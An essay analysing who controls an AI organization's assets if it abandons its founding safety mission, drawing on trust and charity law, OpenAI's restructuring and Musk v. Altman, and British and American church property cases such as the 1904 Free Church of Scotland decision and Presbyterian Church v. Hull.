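# Who keeps the assets when an AI organization abandons its founding safety mission

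## The legal background and the OpenAI example

Some organizations that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began by promising to develop it safely and for everyone's benefit, and some of them raised donations on that promise. If such an organization later changes direction, people may dispute who controls its assets, such as cash, software, patents, or shares in a business that grew out of its research. Courts and state officials mostly apply older law to these disputes, developed for trusts, charities and ordinary companies.

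Suppose donors give $50 million to a new nonprofit laboratory that promises to build AI safely and share its results with the public. After a few years, the directors conclude that donations cannot pay for the computing power they need, so they bring in investors, start selling products and stop publishing research. Some donors and early employees object that the laboratory has abandoned its mission, and that people who still hold to the mission should direct its assets. The directors answer that they have changed only the means of pursuing the mission, and that the choice was theirs to make. Both groups claim the right to direct the assets, not to keep them for themselves.

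The closest real case is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of its largest early donors, sued it in 2024 over its shift toward profit.

### Trusts, charities and companies with a mission

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* describes a trust as a legal relationship, not an organization. One person, the trustee, holds title to property but must use it for someone else's benefit. The person whose gift creates the trust is the settlor. If a woman leaves $100,000 to a friend to pay for her nephew's schooling, she is the settlor and the friend is the trustee. The friend holds title to the money but must spend it on the nephew's schooling.

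A charitable trust works the same way, except that the benefit goes to the public. California courts read "charitable purpose" broadly to include the relief of poverty, education, religion, health, government functions and other purposes that help the community. Research can almost certainly qualify. In *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out in January 2026 what a plaintiff has to prove under California law: that the settlor meant to create a trust, that there was property to put into it, and that the purpose was charitable.

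Most charities in California take a different form, the nonprofit corporation, which has its own charter and board of directors and may not pay profits to private persons. The state describes its assets as "irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes." Directors may dissolve the charity, but its property must then go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. The California Department of Justice notes that a trustee's duties may be broader than a director's, so it can matter a good deal whether a laboratory owns a donation as a corporation or holds it in trust.

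A charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, so there is usually no obvious person to complain when something goes wrong. State law gives that job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who represents the public's interest in charitable property and can investigate charities and take them to court. California's attorney general generally stays out of boardroom disputes and policy disagreements unless someone also raises the concern that a charity has lost significant assets. A dispute over whether an AI laboratory has become too commercial may or may not involve that concern. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both supervise OpenAI, because it has a Delaware charter and its headquarters are in California.

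A public benefit corporation (PBC) is not a charity at all, despite the name. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, it is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. (Confusingly, California law uses the same three words for an ordinary nonprofit. The abbreviation PBC normally refers to the for-profit kind.)

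The public has little means of enforcing that balance. A PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because they stand to gain from the public benefit. If the directors are informed and disinterested, their decision stands unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Delaware law requires directors to weigh the mission, but they may lawfully decide in a particular case that other interests outweigh it. This duty is looser than the one described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, which says a PBC is "required to advance its stated mission."

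Mission statements reveal little about any of this. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared three leading developers that all say they aim to benefit humanity. Google is a traditional for-profit company, Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a long-term benefit trust, and OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit to a hybrid to a PBC. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. That may be right about how the companies behave, but their legal forms still affect what outsiders can demand of them. An ordinary company raises its money from investors and can usually rewrite its mission without giving anyone a claim to its property, whereas a nonprofit that changes its mission is holding property that donors gave it.

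### General gifts, restricted gifts and investors' capital

An AI laboratory may hold several kinds of money at once, and the duties differ.

A general gift to a nonprofit can support any of its work. On this point, Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow, under which an outright gift for an institution's general purposes creates no trust. The nonprofit must still spend the money on its own charitable purposes, but its directors choose the projects.

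A nonprofit must use a restricted gift for the specific purpose attached to it. In the Restatement's example, a gift to a charitable institution to support medical research creates a charitable trust. Under the 2009 text of the California Code, a corporation similarly counts as a trustee for the purposes of state supervision if it has "accepted property to be used for a particular charitable purpose." The same laboratory could therefore hold one donation as a trustee and own another outright.

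Investors expect a return on their capital, and that capital does not become charitable property because the company has a public-spirited mission. The company's directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, subject in a public benefit corporation to the balancing rule. But in California, at least, a limited partnership or limited liability company that accepts property for charitable use is a charitable trustee to that extent, according to the California Department of Justice. Moving donated assets into a business therefore does not necessarily free them from their charitable purpose.

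Musk and OpenAI disagreed about which kind of gift Musk had made. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter for part of that time and $12.7 million for office rent. Musk said he gave the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source (publishing its technology for others to use) and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that he had made a general gift in line with its existing mission. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the matter for trial.

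Later investments were much larger. Microsoft alone invested $1 billion in July 2019, more than 25 times the $38 million Musk had given in total. But his donations had helped pay for the early research that investors were now buying into, so a dispute over those gifts can become a dispute over the whole enterprise.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Backers including Altman, Musk and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In her order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted the nonprofit's specific purpose, which was to "provide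 funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence."

Safety does not appear in those words. The judge found it in the founders' agreement that "safety should be a first-class requirement." She also listed the founding tenets that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to make it open source, and that no one would run the organization for private gain. Much of the legal difficulty comes from the gap between the broad formal purpose and these more specific promises, since a laboratory can stay well inside a purpose like "funding AI research" while breaking most of the promises that attracted its donors.

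By 2017 the founders had come to think that donations would never cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. They discussed a for-profit affiliate, and Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, the car company he runs. They did not agree, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The nonprofit then moved its employees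 and nearly all of its intellectual property into the new company. OpenAI said that the mission came first but left itself room to change the arrangement, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

After Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion, OpenAI wanted to end the limits on investors' returns. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, its first plan was to leave its nonprofit obligations to a large charitable foundation and continue as a typical for-profit. Lawyers for Delaware and California argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told the newspaper that the state seldom intervenes at this level, and usually does so in cases involving nonprofit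 hospitals.

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the outcome on October 28, 2025, in *Built to benefit everyone*. In what OpenAI calls its recapitalization, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became a PBC, OpenAI Group, under the Foundation's control. The Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

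The recapitalization removed the limits on returns. Under the 2019 design, the nonprofit stood to receive everything above the cap; it now holds ordinary stock that rises in value at the same rate as other shareholders' stock. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented the result as a success for the state, writing in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose and to make safety a priority.

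EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's interest in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year at about $41 million. The Foundation's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The statement no longer includes the 2015 language about financial return.

### What a court or an attorney general has to decide

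A board's freedom to use property depends on whether anyone dedicated it to a purpose. If OpenAI's donors made only general gifts, the nonprofit's stated purposes set the limits, and those purposes are broad enough to leave the board a great deal of room. If a donor attached terms and the nonprofit accepted them, the board holds that money on those terms. Investors' capital is not initially dedicated to a purpose, although a charter or contract can add restrictions.

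If there is a dedicated purpose, the next question is whether the holder has departed from it. OpenAI has maintained that its structure changed but its mission did not. Musk argued that the structure was part of the bargain, so a closed, profit-seeking OpenAI could not be the organization that donors had funded. A court must decide how specific the purpose was before it can choose between these positions. Safety is harder to judge than openness or nonprofit status, because a laboratory that releases a model sooner than its founders would have liked may have abandoned safety or may have estimated the risk differently.

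It is not obvious who should judge whether an organization is keeping to its mission. The nonprofit's board is one candidate, but OpenAI's board approved the recapitalization unanimously, and at the closing every Foundation director except one was also due to sit on the board of the PBC. The people best placed to judge the company were therefore largely the people running it. Courts have faced a similar problem when churches split over doctrine and each side claimed the building. Some judges compared the two sides' beliefs with those of the founders, some accepted the ruling of the church's highest body, and others looked only at deeds and charters.

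Even a clear breach may go without a remedy if nobody with standing (the legal right to sue) sues in time. The attorney general can act for the public. Whether a donor can sue is more contested, and OpenAI argued that Musk could not. It also argued that Musk had waited too long, since his last payment was in September 2020 and he sued in August 2024.

In California, the attorney general can seek the return of charitable funds plus lost income, court orders against particular acts, the removal of directors, and, in serious cases, the dissolution of the charity. None of these remedies would make the objecting donors owners of the assets. If the charity dissolved, its property would pass to another nonprofit with similar purposes, and the objectors would control it only if they ran that nonprofit.

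## The founding-principles test in British church cases

British judges developed the founding-principles test in the early nineteenth century, when Protestant congregations often split. The test gives the property to the group that has kept the organization's original principles, even if it is a tiny minority. Of the rules courts have used for divided churches, this one most favors people who object to a change of direction. In 1904 judges used it to transfer the entire property of one of Scotland's largest churches from the majority to about two dozen ministers and their followers.

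### How the test works

Scottish courts at first refused to look into the religious reasons for a split and sided with the majority. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor and Britain's most senior judge, replaced that rule in an 1813 case. In that case, summarized in *Craigdallie And Others v Aikman And Others*, a congregation that had left the Church of Scotland in 1737 bought a chapel with its members' subscriptions and later divided over whether a magistrate may suppress heresy. Eldon held that the chapel should go to those who kept the principles on which the congregation had first united. According to Cranmer's *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, he did not find that English law would make people forfeit property "for adhering to the opinions and principles" they had started with.

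Four years later, in *Attorney General v Pearson*, Eldon had to interpret a much vaguer document. The trust deeds of a meeting house in Wolverhampton dedicated it to the service and worship of God without specifying what kind of worship. Its minister had taught Unitarianism, which rejects the doctrine that God is three persons, for three years before he started to preach the Trinity, and a fight over his position followed. According to the Monthly Repository's *Proceedings in Chancery regarding Unitarians*, the opposing trustees answered that the founders had wanted a place for worship "without regard to any particular tenets." Eldon would not let the majority's current opinion settle the matter. He said the court had to look at the nature of the original institution, because following the majority "would be to make a new institution."

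That passage is still good law. The UK Supreme Court judges Neuberger, Sumption and Hodge (2014), in *Shergill and others v Khaira and others*, quoted it when they restated the test, which comes down to four questions:

1. On what principles did people give the property? The court starts with the trust deed or the association's founding agreement.
2. Which of those principles were fundamental? Minor changes in doctrine or administration do not matter.
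3. Did the founders reserve a power to change the fundamental principles?
4. If they did not, which group still holds those principles? That group takes the property, whatever its size.

### The Free Church of Scotland, 1900–1905

The Free Church of Scotland began in 1843, when 451 ministers left the established Church of Scotland in protest at interference by the civil courts. Its founders still held the "Establishment principle," that the state has a duty to recognize and support religion. Thomas Chalmers, who presided over the Free Church's first General Assembly (its governing body), said they would gladly return to a purer established church.

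By the 1890s most of the church cared much less about this and wanted to join the United Presbyterians, who opposed any state church. In *The Scottish Church Case*, Orr, a theologian writing for the side that later lost in court, reports that the General Assembly approved the union by 643 votes to 27. The Free Church took roughly 300,000 communicants (full members) into the new United Free Church on October 31, 1900. Orr counts 27 ministers who stayed out, while *The Spectator* (1904) counted 24, with about 5,000 communicants.

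The dissenters sued within weeks, claiming all the church's property. This included colleges, offices, churches, manses (ministers' houses) and mission premises around the world, along with funds that The Spectator put at well over £1 million.

The minority lost at trial in Scotland and again on appeal. Six judges then heard the case in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, but one of them, Lord Shand, died before judgment. Orr and the Free Presbyterian Magazine (1904) both report that the six had split evenly, which would have left the Scottish decision in place. Cranmer, a scholar of church law, treats the story as speculation. Seven judges reheard the case, and on August 1, 1904, five of them found for the minority.

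Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, said that a court should not judge whether a doctrine was sound, but only determine "what was the original purpose of the trust." To find that purpose, he relied heavily on Chalmers's address of 1843, which the first General Assembly had adopted unanimously and the church had then sent to possible supporters when asking for money. On this view, the Establishment principle was part of the purpose for which donors had given money.

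All five judges in the majority held that the Establishment principle was fundamental. Lord Lindley, one of the two dissenters, could not accept that an opinion about the duty of the state was a fundamental doctrine that could never be modified. The judges also considered predestination, the teaching that God chose in advance who would be saved. The Free Church had softened its position on this in 1892, and Halsbury thought that was a breach too. The other judges were less sure, and contemporaries counted their views differently. Orr has two judges siding with Halsbury, whereas The Churchman's *The Month* says that at least three of the five left the question open. The Establishment principle was enough to decide the case without settling this question.

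The church's best remaining argument was that its General Assembly could change any doctrine under the Barrier Act, a church law of 1697 that allowed alterations to the church's constitution if a majority of its regional councils agreed. Lord Davey answered that the law was "a procedure Act, and not an enabling Act", because it regulated whatever powers the Assembly had and added none. Lord Alverstone accepted that the Assembly could make some changes in doctrine, but not changes that destroyed the church's essential principles. Lindley pointed out that the church's model trust deed, drafted in 1844, expressly mentioned future unions with other Christian bodies. Alverstone replied that a union could not be used to divert the funds to a body that rejected the church's fundamental principles.

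Lord Macnaghten, the other dissenter, objected that the majority had treated Chalmers's sermon as "a sort of prospectus" and the church as a company selling shares. He thought the real question was whether the Free Church was "a dead branch and not a living Church." But even Lindley accepted that the Free Church had to remain Christian and Protestant, and probably Presbyterian as well. The Churchman concluded from this that the seven judges hardly differed on legal principle, but disagreed about whether this particular belief was one of the fixed ones.

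The facts on that point were more mixed than the result suggests. Orr quotes a speech, given within two months of the 1843 address, in which Chalmers proposed leaving the question of state churches to be settled in the millennium. In the same year the Free Church sent William Cunningham to raise money in the United States, where churches asked about its position before they would give. Cunningham told them the Establishment principle was a "purely theoretical" question, and Orr says that many thousands of pounds came in expressly on that ground.

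The judgment left about thirty congregations owning property that had served a church of 300,000. According to Hansard (1904), the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, told the House of Commons two days later that the government had not yet considered the matter. The position could not last. In April 1905 a Royal Commission recommended that Parliament set up a further commission with the power to divide the property equitably, according to Law & Religion UK's *Not just the importance of being quorate* (2012), and the Churches (Scotland) Act 1905 did so. The House of Lords had declared that the United Free Church had no right to any of the property. Parliament replaced that order with a division between the two churches on grounds of fairness, but it did not reconsider which was the true Free Church or repeal the founding-principles test.

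### How British courts use the test now

*Shergill v Khaira* concerned three Sikh temples in Bradford, Birmingham and High Wycombe. A 1991 deed gave the temples' religious leader "or his successor" the power to replace trustees. When a man claiming to be the successor used that power, the trustees denied that he was. The Court of Appeal halted the case because it thought a secular court had no standards for deciding who the successor was. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling and sent the dispute back for trial.

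The judges said that courts will not decide whether a belief is true, but must decide what a body's beliefs are if property rights depend on it. Cranmer (2014), in *Is religious doctrine justiciable?*, thought the ruling might slightly widen the circumstances in which courts feel able to step in.

Neuberger and colleagues also discussed a problem common among young organizations, where money arrives before anyone writes down the terms. Under a 1907 ruling, *Attorney-General v Mathieson*, trustees who receive donations for vague charitable purposes have implied authority to write a more precise deed later. That deed governs the charity unless a court sets it aside for departing from the donors' general aims, and only the attorney general, or possibly a donor, can ask for that. The Supreme Court left the point for trial and called this area of law "surprisingly undeveloped." If the 1907 ruling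 holds, a charter that a laboratory adopts years after its first donations could fix the terms of those earlier gifts.

British courts can also avoid the test through cy pres, a court's power to redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when the original one fails. Parliament has widened this power since the 1904 decision. In *Varsani v Jesani*, a dispute over a Hindu temple in London, the Court of Appeal said it would otherwise have had to apply the old church cases.

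The Free Church split again in January 2000, this time mainly over discipline. Twenty-two suspended ministers left to form the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing) and claimed all or a share of the property. They argued that a right of "continued protest" was fundamental to the church and that the majority had abandoned it. Gau's *Recent Ecclesiastical Cases* reports Lady Paton's 2005 decision that this right was not a fundamental principle. She found that neither side had departed from the church's basic tenets, so the existing church kept all the property.

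In a later case over a church on the island of Skye, the breakaway congregation lost an appeal in 2011. But when the Free Church lifted its long-standing ban on singing hymns, the breakaway group said this was the departure from founding principles it had been unable to prove before, according to The Aquila Report's *Battle over Free Church of Scotland property may turn over hymn singing*. A win under this test therefore covers only the changes the majority has made so far.

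### Five objectors out of 200

The reasoning in these cases does not depend on religion. Halsbury said that calling a body a church did not exempt it from the ordinary rules about money given for a purpose, and the same logic should cover a secular charity whose donors gave on trust. American courts have rejected the test for churches, so the following example assumes a laboratory in Britain.

Suppose the laboratory is a nonprofit association with 200 members. Its charter promises that if another project is closer to building advanced AI and is more careful about safety, the laboratory will stop competing and help that project. Donors have given £50 million on trust for the purposes in the charter. A safer project then pulls ahead, the members vote 195 to 5 to delete the promise, and the five objectors ask a court for the money.

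The five can probably show that the promise was among the terms of the gifts, particularly if the laboratory quoted the charter when it asked for donations. If most of the £50 million arrived before the charter existed, the majority can argue that those donors were only supporting AI research. The five would then have to rely on the 1907 ruling and show that the charter made the donors' general aims more precise without changing them.

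It is harder to predict whether a court would find the promise fundamental. The majority will say that standing aside was only a means to safe AI, and that the members could revise it as they learned more. The objectors will say that plenty of laboratories promise safety and that this promise was the reason to fund this one. A court would look at how prominent the promise was in the founding documents. If it was one clause among thirty, the majority would probably keep the £50 million. If the founders built their appeals around it, the five would have a strong argument, even though everyone had thought the situation unlikely to arise. The Free Church's leaders had regarded a return to the state church as practically impossible, and they still lost the property over it.

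Suppose the five win that point, and the 97.5% majority then relies on a charter clause that permits amendments by a two-thirds vote. Under Davey's reasoning this is not enough, because the clause sets the procedure for making permitted changes but doesn't define which changes are permitted. The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904) took the judgment to mean that a church needs a deed "specially and clearly reserving that power" before it can alter its creed. The majority would therefore win if the clause specifically allowed members to change the promise or the laboratory's purposes. A looser reservation, like OpenAI's 2019 remark that it might update its "implementation," would more naturally cover changes to how the laboratory pursues its purposes than changes to the purposes themselves.

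If the majority has no such clause, the five take control of the whole £50 million. Their small number makes no legal difference. They are 2.5% of the members, and the Free Church minority won with 4% of the Assembly vote and under 2% of the communicants. But the five could not use the money to build a rival laboratory, because the promise they went to court to defend requires them to stop competing and help the safer project.

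### Dead founders and living members

Many people at the time found the 1904 result outrageous. Orr complained that the judges had put a living church under the rule of the "dead hand." Christopher Johnston, a senior lawyer for the Church of Scotland, argued that Christian communities must be free to develop as circumstances change. The complaint has some force for AI, because a laboratory's founders may be guessing about technology that does not yet exist. A promise to help whichever project is safer could do harm if the leading project's reputation for safety turned out to be undeserved. Members who discovered this would be better placed to judge than the people who wrote the charter.

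Halsbury replied that people may change their beliefs, but when donors have left money for a particular object, "their successors have no right to change the object endowed." The 643 could have joined the union the next day and given up the buildings. Lord Robertson, the only Scottish judge among the five, added that justice means giving people "not what fits them, but what belongs to them." Cranmer and the legal scholar Francis Lyall both think the case was correctly decided.

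The reply is persuasive for money that donors gave because of the promise. Founders who want later members to be able to change course can say so in the deed, and donors can then decide whether to give on those terms. The reply is much less persuasive for the rest of the money. By 1900 the Free Church had been collecting funds for 57 years, and many of the later donors presumably belonged to the majority that voted for union, or would have supported it. Cunningham's American donors had given on nearly the opposite understanding from the one the court enforced. If the reason for the test is that donors relied on certain terms, a court should ask which donors relied on which terms, and it will often find that each side has a good claim to part of the property. The 1904 judges awarded all of the Free Church's property to one side, and Parliament had to pass a law to divide it.

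## How American courts decide church property disputes

The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the founding-principles test to a church property dispute in 1872, and in 1969 it held that the Constitution forbids any American court to do so. Judges now either accept the decision of the church's highest body or work out who owns the property from deeds, charters and statutes. Under both methods, it makes no difference which side has kept the original beliefs. An AI laboratory is not a church, so it matters whether the Court's reasons for the ban also apply to secular charities.

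### Deference to the highest church body

In 1865 the General Assembly of the Presbyterian Church told its congregations to question applicants from the South. Anyone who had voluntarily aided the rebellion, or who believed that slavery was a divine institution, had to repent before joining. The church's regional council in Louisville, Kentucky, refused to obey and published a pamphlet calling the Assembly's recent positions heretical. The Walnut Street Church in Louisville then split. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Jones* (1872), most of the members sided with the Assembly, while most of the elders and trustees, who controlled the building, sided with the pamphlet.

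The elders' lawyers relied on the founding-principles test. They argued that the Assembly had broken with the church's fundamental principles by pledging the church's loyalty to the civil government, so the property belonged to the minority who had kept them. Kentucky's highest court had accepted much of this argument in an earlier suit. It had read the church's constitution for itself and decided that the Assembly had exceeded its powers.

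The Supreme Court ruled for the members who supported the Assembly. Justice Samuel Miller sorted church property disputes into three classes:

- A donor gave the property on an express trust to support a particular doctrine. Courts can hold the church to that trust.
- The congregation is independent and no such trust exists. Courts apply the ordinary rules for voluntary associations, which usually means that the majority or the elected officers decide.
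- The congregation belongs to a larger denomination with governing bodies above it. Courts must accept the decision of the highest of those bodies that has ruled on the matter.

Walnut Street belonged to a larger denomination. The General Assembly had recognized one side as the true congregation, and that settled the case.

Miller gave two reasons for deferring. First, judges could not expect to know the law and faith of every church as well as its ablest members. Second, people who join a church with its own government give an "implied consent" to that government, and he wrote that it would be "a vain consent" if anyone who lost inside the church could ask a secular court to reverse the decision.

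McConnell and Goodrich, in *On Resolving Church Property Disputes* (2016), dispute both reasons. They think a judge's ignorance of theology is a good reason to avoid theological questions but a poor reason to side with one party over who owns a building. On consent, they answer that a congregation joining a denomination "consents to what it consents to," and that the parties are usually disputing how much it agreed to. Goodrich works for the Becket Fund, a religious-liberty law firm that has filed briefs in these cases, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

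### The ban on judging doctrine

*Watson* did not interpret the Constitution, so states remained free to use the founding-principles test. Under Georgia's version, courts presumed that a local church held its property in trust for the national church, but the trust lasted only while the national church kept the tenets it had held when the local church joined.

In 1966 two Presbyterian congregations in Savannah voted to leave their denomination. They objected to its ordaining women, making statements about the Vietnam War and supporting the removal of Bible reading from public schools, among other things. The trial judge asked a jury to decide whether the denomination's actions amounted to "a fundamental or substantial abandonment of the original tenets and doctrines." The jury found that they did, and the congregations kept their buildings.

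The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in *Presbyterian Church v. Hull* (1969). Justice William Brennan explained that Georgia's test required a court to interpret a church's earlier doctrine in order to decide whether the church had departed substantially from it. The court then had to weigh one belief against another to decide whether the point was important enough in the church's theology to end the trust. British judges had done both in the Free Church case. Brennan held that the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion and prohibits the state from establishing a religion, forbids American judges to do either.

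The U.S. Supreme Court has since extended deference further than Miller's case required. In 1976 it overturned an Illinois ruling that the Serbian Orthodox Church had exceeded its authority under its own law when it removed a bishop and reorganized his diocese. Courts can therefore defer to a church's highest body even when the losing side says that body broke the church's own rules.

### Neutral principles and the split among the states

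Brennan's opinion in *Hull* also mentioned "neutral principles of law, developed for use in all property disputes." Georgia's courts adopted this approach, and the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed it in *Jones v. Wolf* (1979). A majority of the members of the Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon had voted to join a different Presbyterian denomination, and the original denomination recognized the minority as the true congregation. Under *Watson*, the minority would have won. The Georgia courts instead read the deeds, the state's trust statutes and the original denomination's constitution, found no trust in that denomination's favor, and gave the property to the majority.

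By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that states may use this method. But it sent the case back because the Georgia courts had not explained why the majority of the congregation represented the local church. They could rely on majority rule but not on religious doctrine. The four dissenters would have required every court to defer to the denomination. The Court's majority answered that denominations could protect themselves with little effort before any dispute arose, by amending deeds or charters or by writing an express trust into their own constitutions. Courts would enforce the result if it was "embodied in some legally cognizable form."

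Several denominations quickly acted on this suggestion. The Episcopal Church adopted a rule in 1979 declaring that every parish held its property in trust for the denomination, and the largest Presbyterian body adopted a similar one in the early 1980s. Most parishes did not change their deeds. State courts then had to decide whether a denomination could create a trust over property it did not own.

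American courts disagree about when a denomination's rules create a trust over a congregation's property. Some take what McConnell and Goodrich call the strict approach, in which a church rule creates a trust only if it would do so under the law that applies to everyone else. In 2009 the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled for a breakaway parish, holding that only the owner of property can declare a trust over it. Other courts take the hybrid approach and give weight to the denomination's rules even if ordinary trust law would not. In 2011 the Georgia Supreme Court found that a congregation's deeds showed no intent to create a trust and that the denomination had not complied with the state's express trust statute. It still awarded the property to the denomination, because the denomination's constitution contained a trust clause and the congregation had chosen to affiliate.

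McConnell and Goodrich cite a 2008 count in which 29 states had adopted some form of neutral principles, 9 still deferred, and 12 had no clear rule. Of those 29 states, 9 used the strict approach, 9 used the hybrid, and 11 had not made clear which. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, since the law in some states is ambiguous or changing.

The choice of approach usually affects who wins. In *Owning Church Property*, Saxer surveyed decisions from around the country and found that the denomination won all but one of the cases in which courts deferred or used the hybrid approach. In the ten states that seemed to use the strict approach, each side won about half the time. Even a strict court may rule for the denomination if the local church has signed the right document. In Oregon, for example, a congregation had amended its articles of incorporation to say that it held all its property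 in trust for the denomination. Saxer, who prefers deference or the hybrid approach, found no clear pattern of judges in conservative states favoring conservative breakaway churches.

### A parish in California

St. James Parish in Newport Beach, California, voted to leave the Episcopal Church in 2004, the year after the denomination ordained an openly gay bishop. With the support of a majority of its congregation, it joined the Anglican Church of Uganda. The parish had held the deeds to its church since 1950, when the local bishop transferred the land for less than $100.

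In the *Episcopal Church Cases* (2009), the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether the deeds settled the matter, and it ruled for the denomination. The judges said they were using neutral principles, but McConnell and Goodrich classify the decision as hybrid, as does Saxer. The court first noted that the congregation had agreed, in its 1947 application to become a parish, to follow the denomination's constitution and canons (its internal laws), and that its 1949 articles of incorporation made those rules part of its own. One of the canons, the 1979 trust clause, let a parish control its property only "so long as" the parish remained part of the Episcopal Church.

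A 1982 state law strengthened the denomination's case. Under that law, a religious corporation holds its assets in trust if the governing documents of a "superior religious body" expressly say so, and only an amendment to those documents can end the trust. The parish therefore could not end the trust by amending its own articles.

The parish replied that its members had paid for additional land and maintained the buildings for more than 50 years. The court doubted that anyone could now tell whether those members had meant to support an Episcopal church or St. James regardless of its affiliation, and thought that different members would probably have given different answers. It considered only the intentions recorded in legal documents.

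Justice Joyce Kennard agreed with the result because the 1982 law required it, but she denied that the court had applied a neutral principle. Under ordinary trust law, people cannot declare that property someone else owns is held in trust for them. She thought the denomination might well have lost without the 1982 law. That law covers only religious corporations, so a foundation could not use it to claim a laboratory's property.

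Texas reached the opposite result over the same 1979 canon. The diocese of Fort Worth had amended its rules in 1989 to reject the trust, and the denomination did not object for about twenty years. According to Saxer, the Texas Supreme Court held in 2020 that even if the canon had created a trust, the diocese could revoke it, because trusts are revocable under Texas law unless their terms expressly say otherwise.

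### Whether the ban covers a safety mission

None of these courts could ask whether the denomination had abandoned its founding beliefs. There is a short argument that a court could ask this about an AI laboratory:

1. The ban on judging departures from doctrine rests on the First Amendment's religion clauses.
2. A mission to develop AI safely is not a religious doctrine.
3. So the ban does not stop a court from deciding whether a laboratory has departed from its safety mission.

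*Hull* rests on the First Amendment and gives no separate reason that would cover a secular charity. A promise to test AI models before release is plainly secular, however strongly people believe in it, so *Hull* should not bar a court from applying the founding-principles test to an AI organization. But objectors would still have to show that someone had dedicated the property to the mission, and a state court could refuse to use the test for reasons unrelated to religion, most obviously those Miller gave in *Watson*.

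His argument from consent does not depend on religion. He wrote that religious organizations come before the courts "in the same attitude as other voluntary associations for benevolent or charitable purposes." If joining a church means accepting its government, joining a laboratory or giving it money might mean accepting its board's authority, including the power to decide what the mission requires.

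Courts treat secular groups similarly. Saxer found that they generally side with the national body when a fraternal organization splits. The California State Grange, a branch of a national farmers' association, held title to its own headquarters. After the association revoked the branch's charter in 2013, a California appeals court followed the St. James decision and gave the association the property to hold for a reorganized state branch. The branch had agreed to follow the association's rules, which provided for this.

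However, the Grange case was about which body had authority under rules that both had accepted. The outcome did not depend on whether the national association had abandoned farmers. Consent also covers only the people who gave it and the decisions they agreed to leave to others. An employee who joins a laboratory probably accepts that the board will set its strategy. A donor who gave money on a written condition has not agreed that the board may drop it, and the public has not consented at all.

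Miller treated property given on an express trust separately, and said courts could enforce the donor's purpose. *Hull* now prevents a court from doing so if it would have to interpret religious doctrine, but enforcing a trust for AI safety would not require that. The consent argument is strongest for general gifts, which leave the choice of projects to the directors.

The other objection is that judges may be no better at assessing AI safety than at assessing theology. Whether a new model is safe enough to release can depend on tests that few people understand, and specialists often disagree. A judge who overruled a laboratory's board might well make a worse decision than the board did.

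Courts have no acceptable way to choose between experts on the Trinity, but they regularly settle technical disagreements, such as whether one company's chip infringes another's patent, whether a surgeon's technique fell below professional standards, or whether a contractor built a bridge to the agreed specification. Each side calls expert witnesses and questions the other's, so a judge or jury without engineering training can decide whether the defendant met an existing standard. Whether a laboratory ran the tests it promised is an ordinary question of fact that courts can decide the same way.

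Expert evidence helps less with the second step in Brennan's analysis, deciding how important the broken promise was. An expert can explain what a laboratory's outside testing achieved, but not whether the founders would have regarded the laboratory as a different organization without it. McConnell and Goodrich quote an assessment that in British courts the distinction between fundamental and minor changes "largely depended upon the predilections of the judges." A judge reading a secular charter could have the same difficulty deciding which changes are fundamental, and it would be worse if the charter promised only that the laboratory would develop AI responsibly.

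Even if judges may lack the expertise to assess safety, it does not follow that the board should decide. The directors know more about the technology, but they are defending their own decision. A judge who cannot tell whether a release was safe can still decide whether the board broke a specific promise.

### When a laboratory's board and staff split

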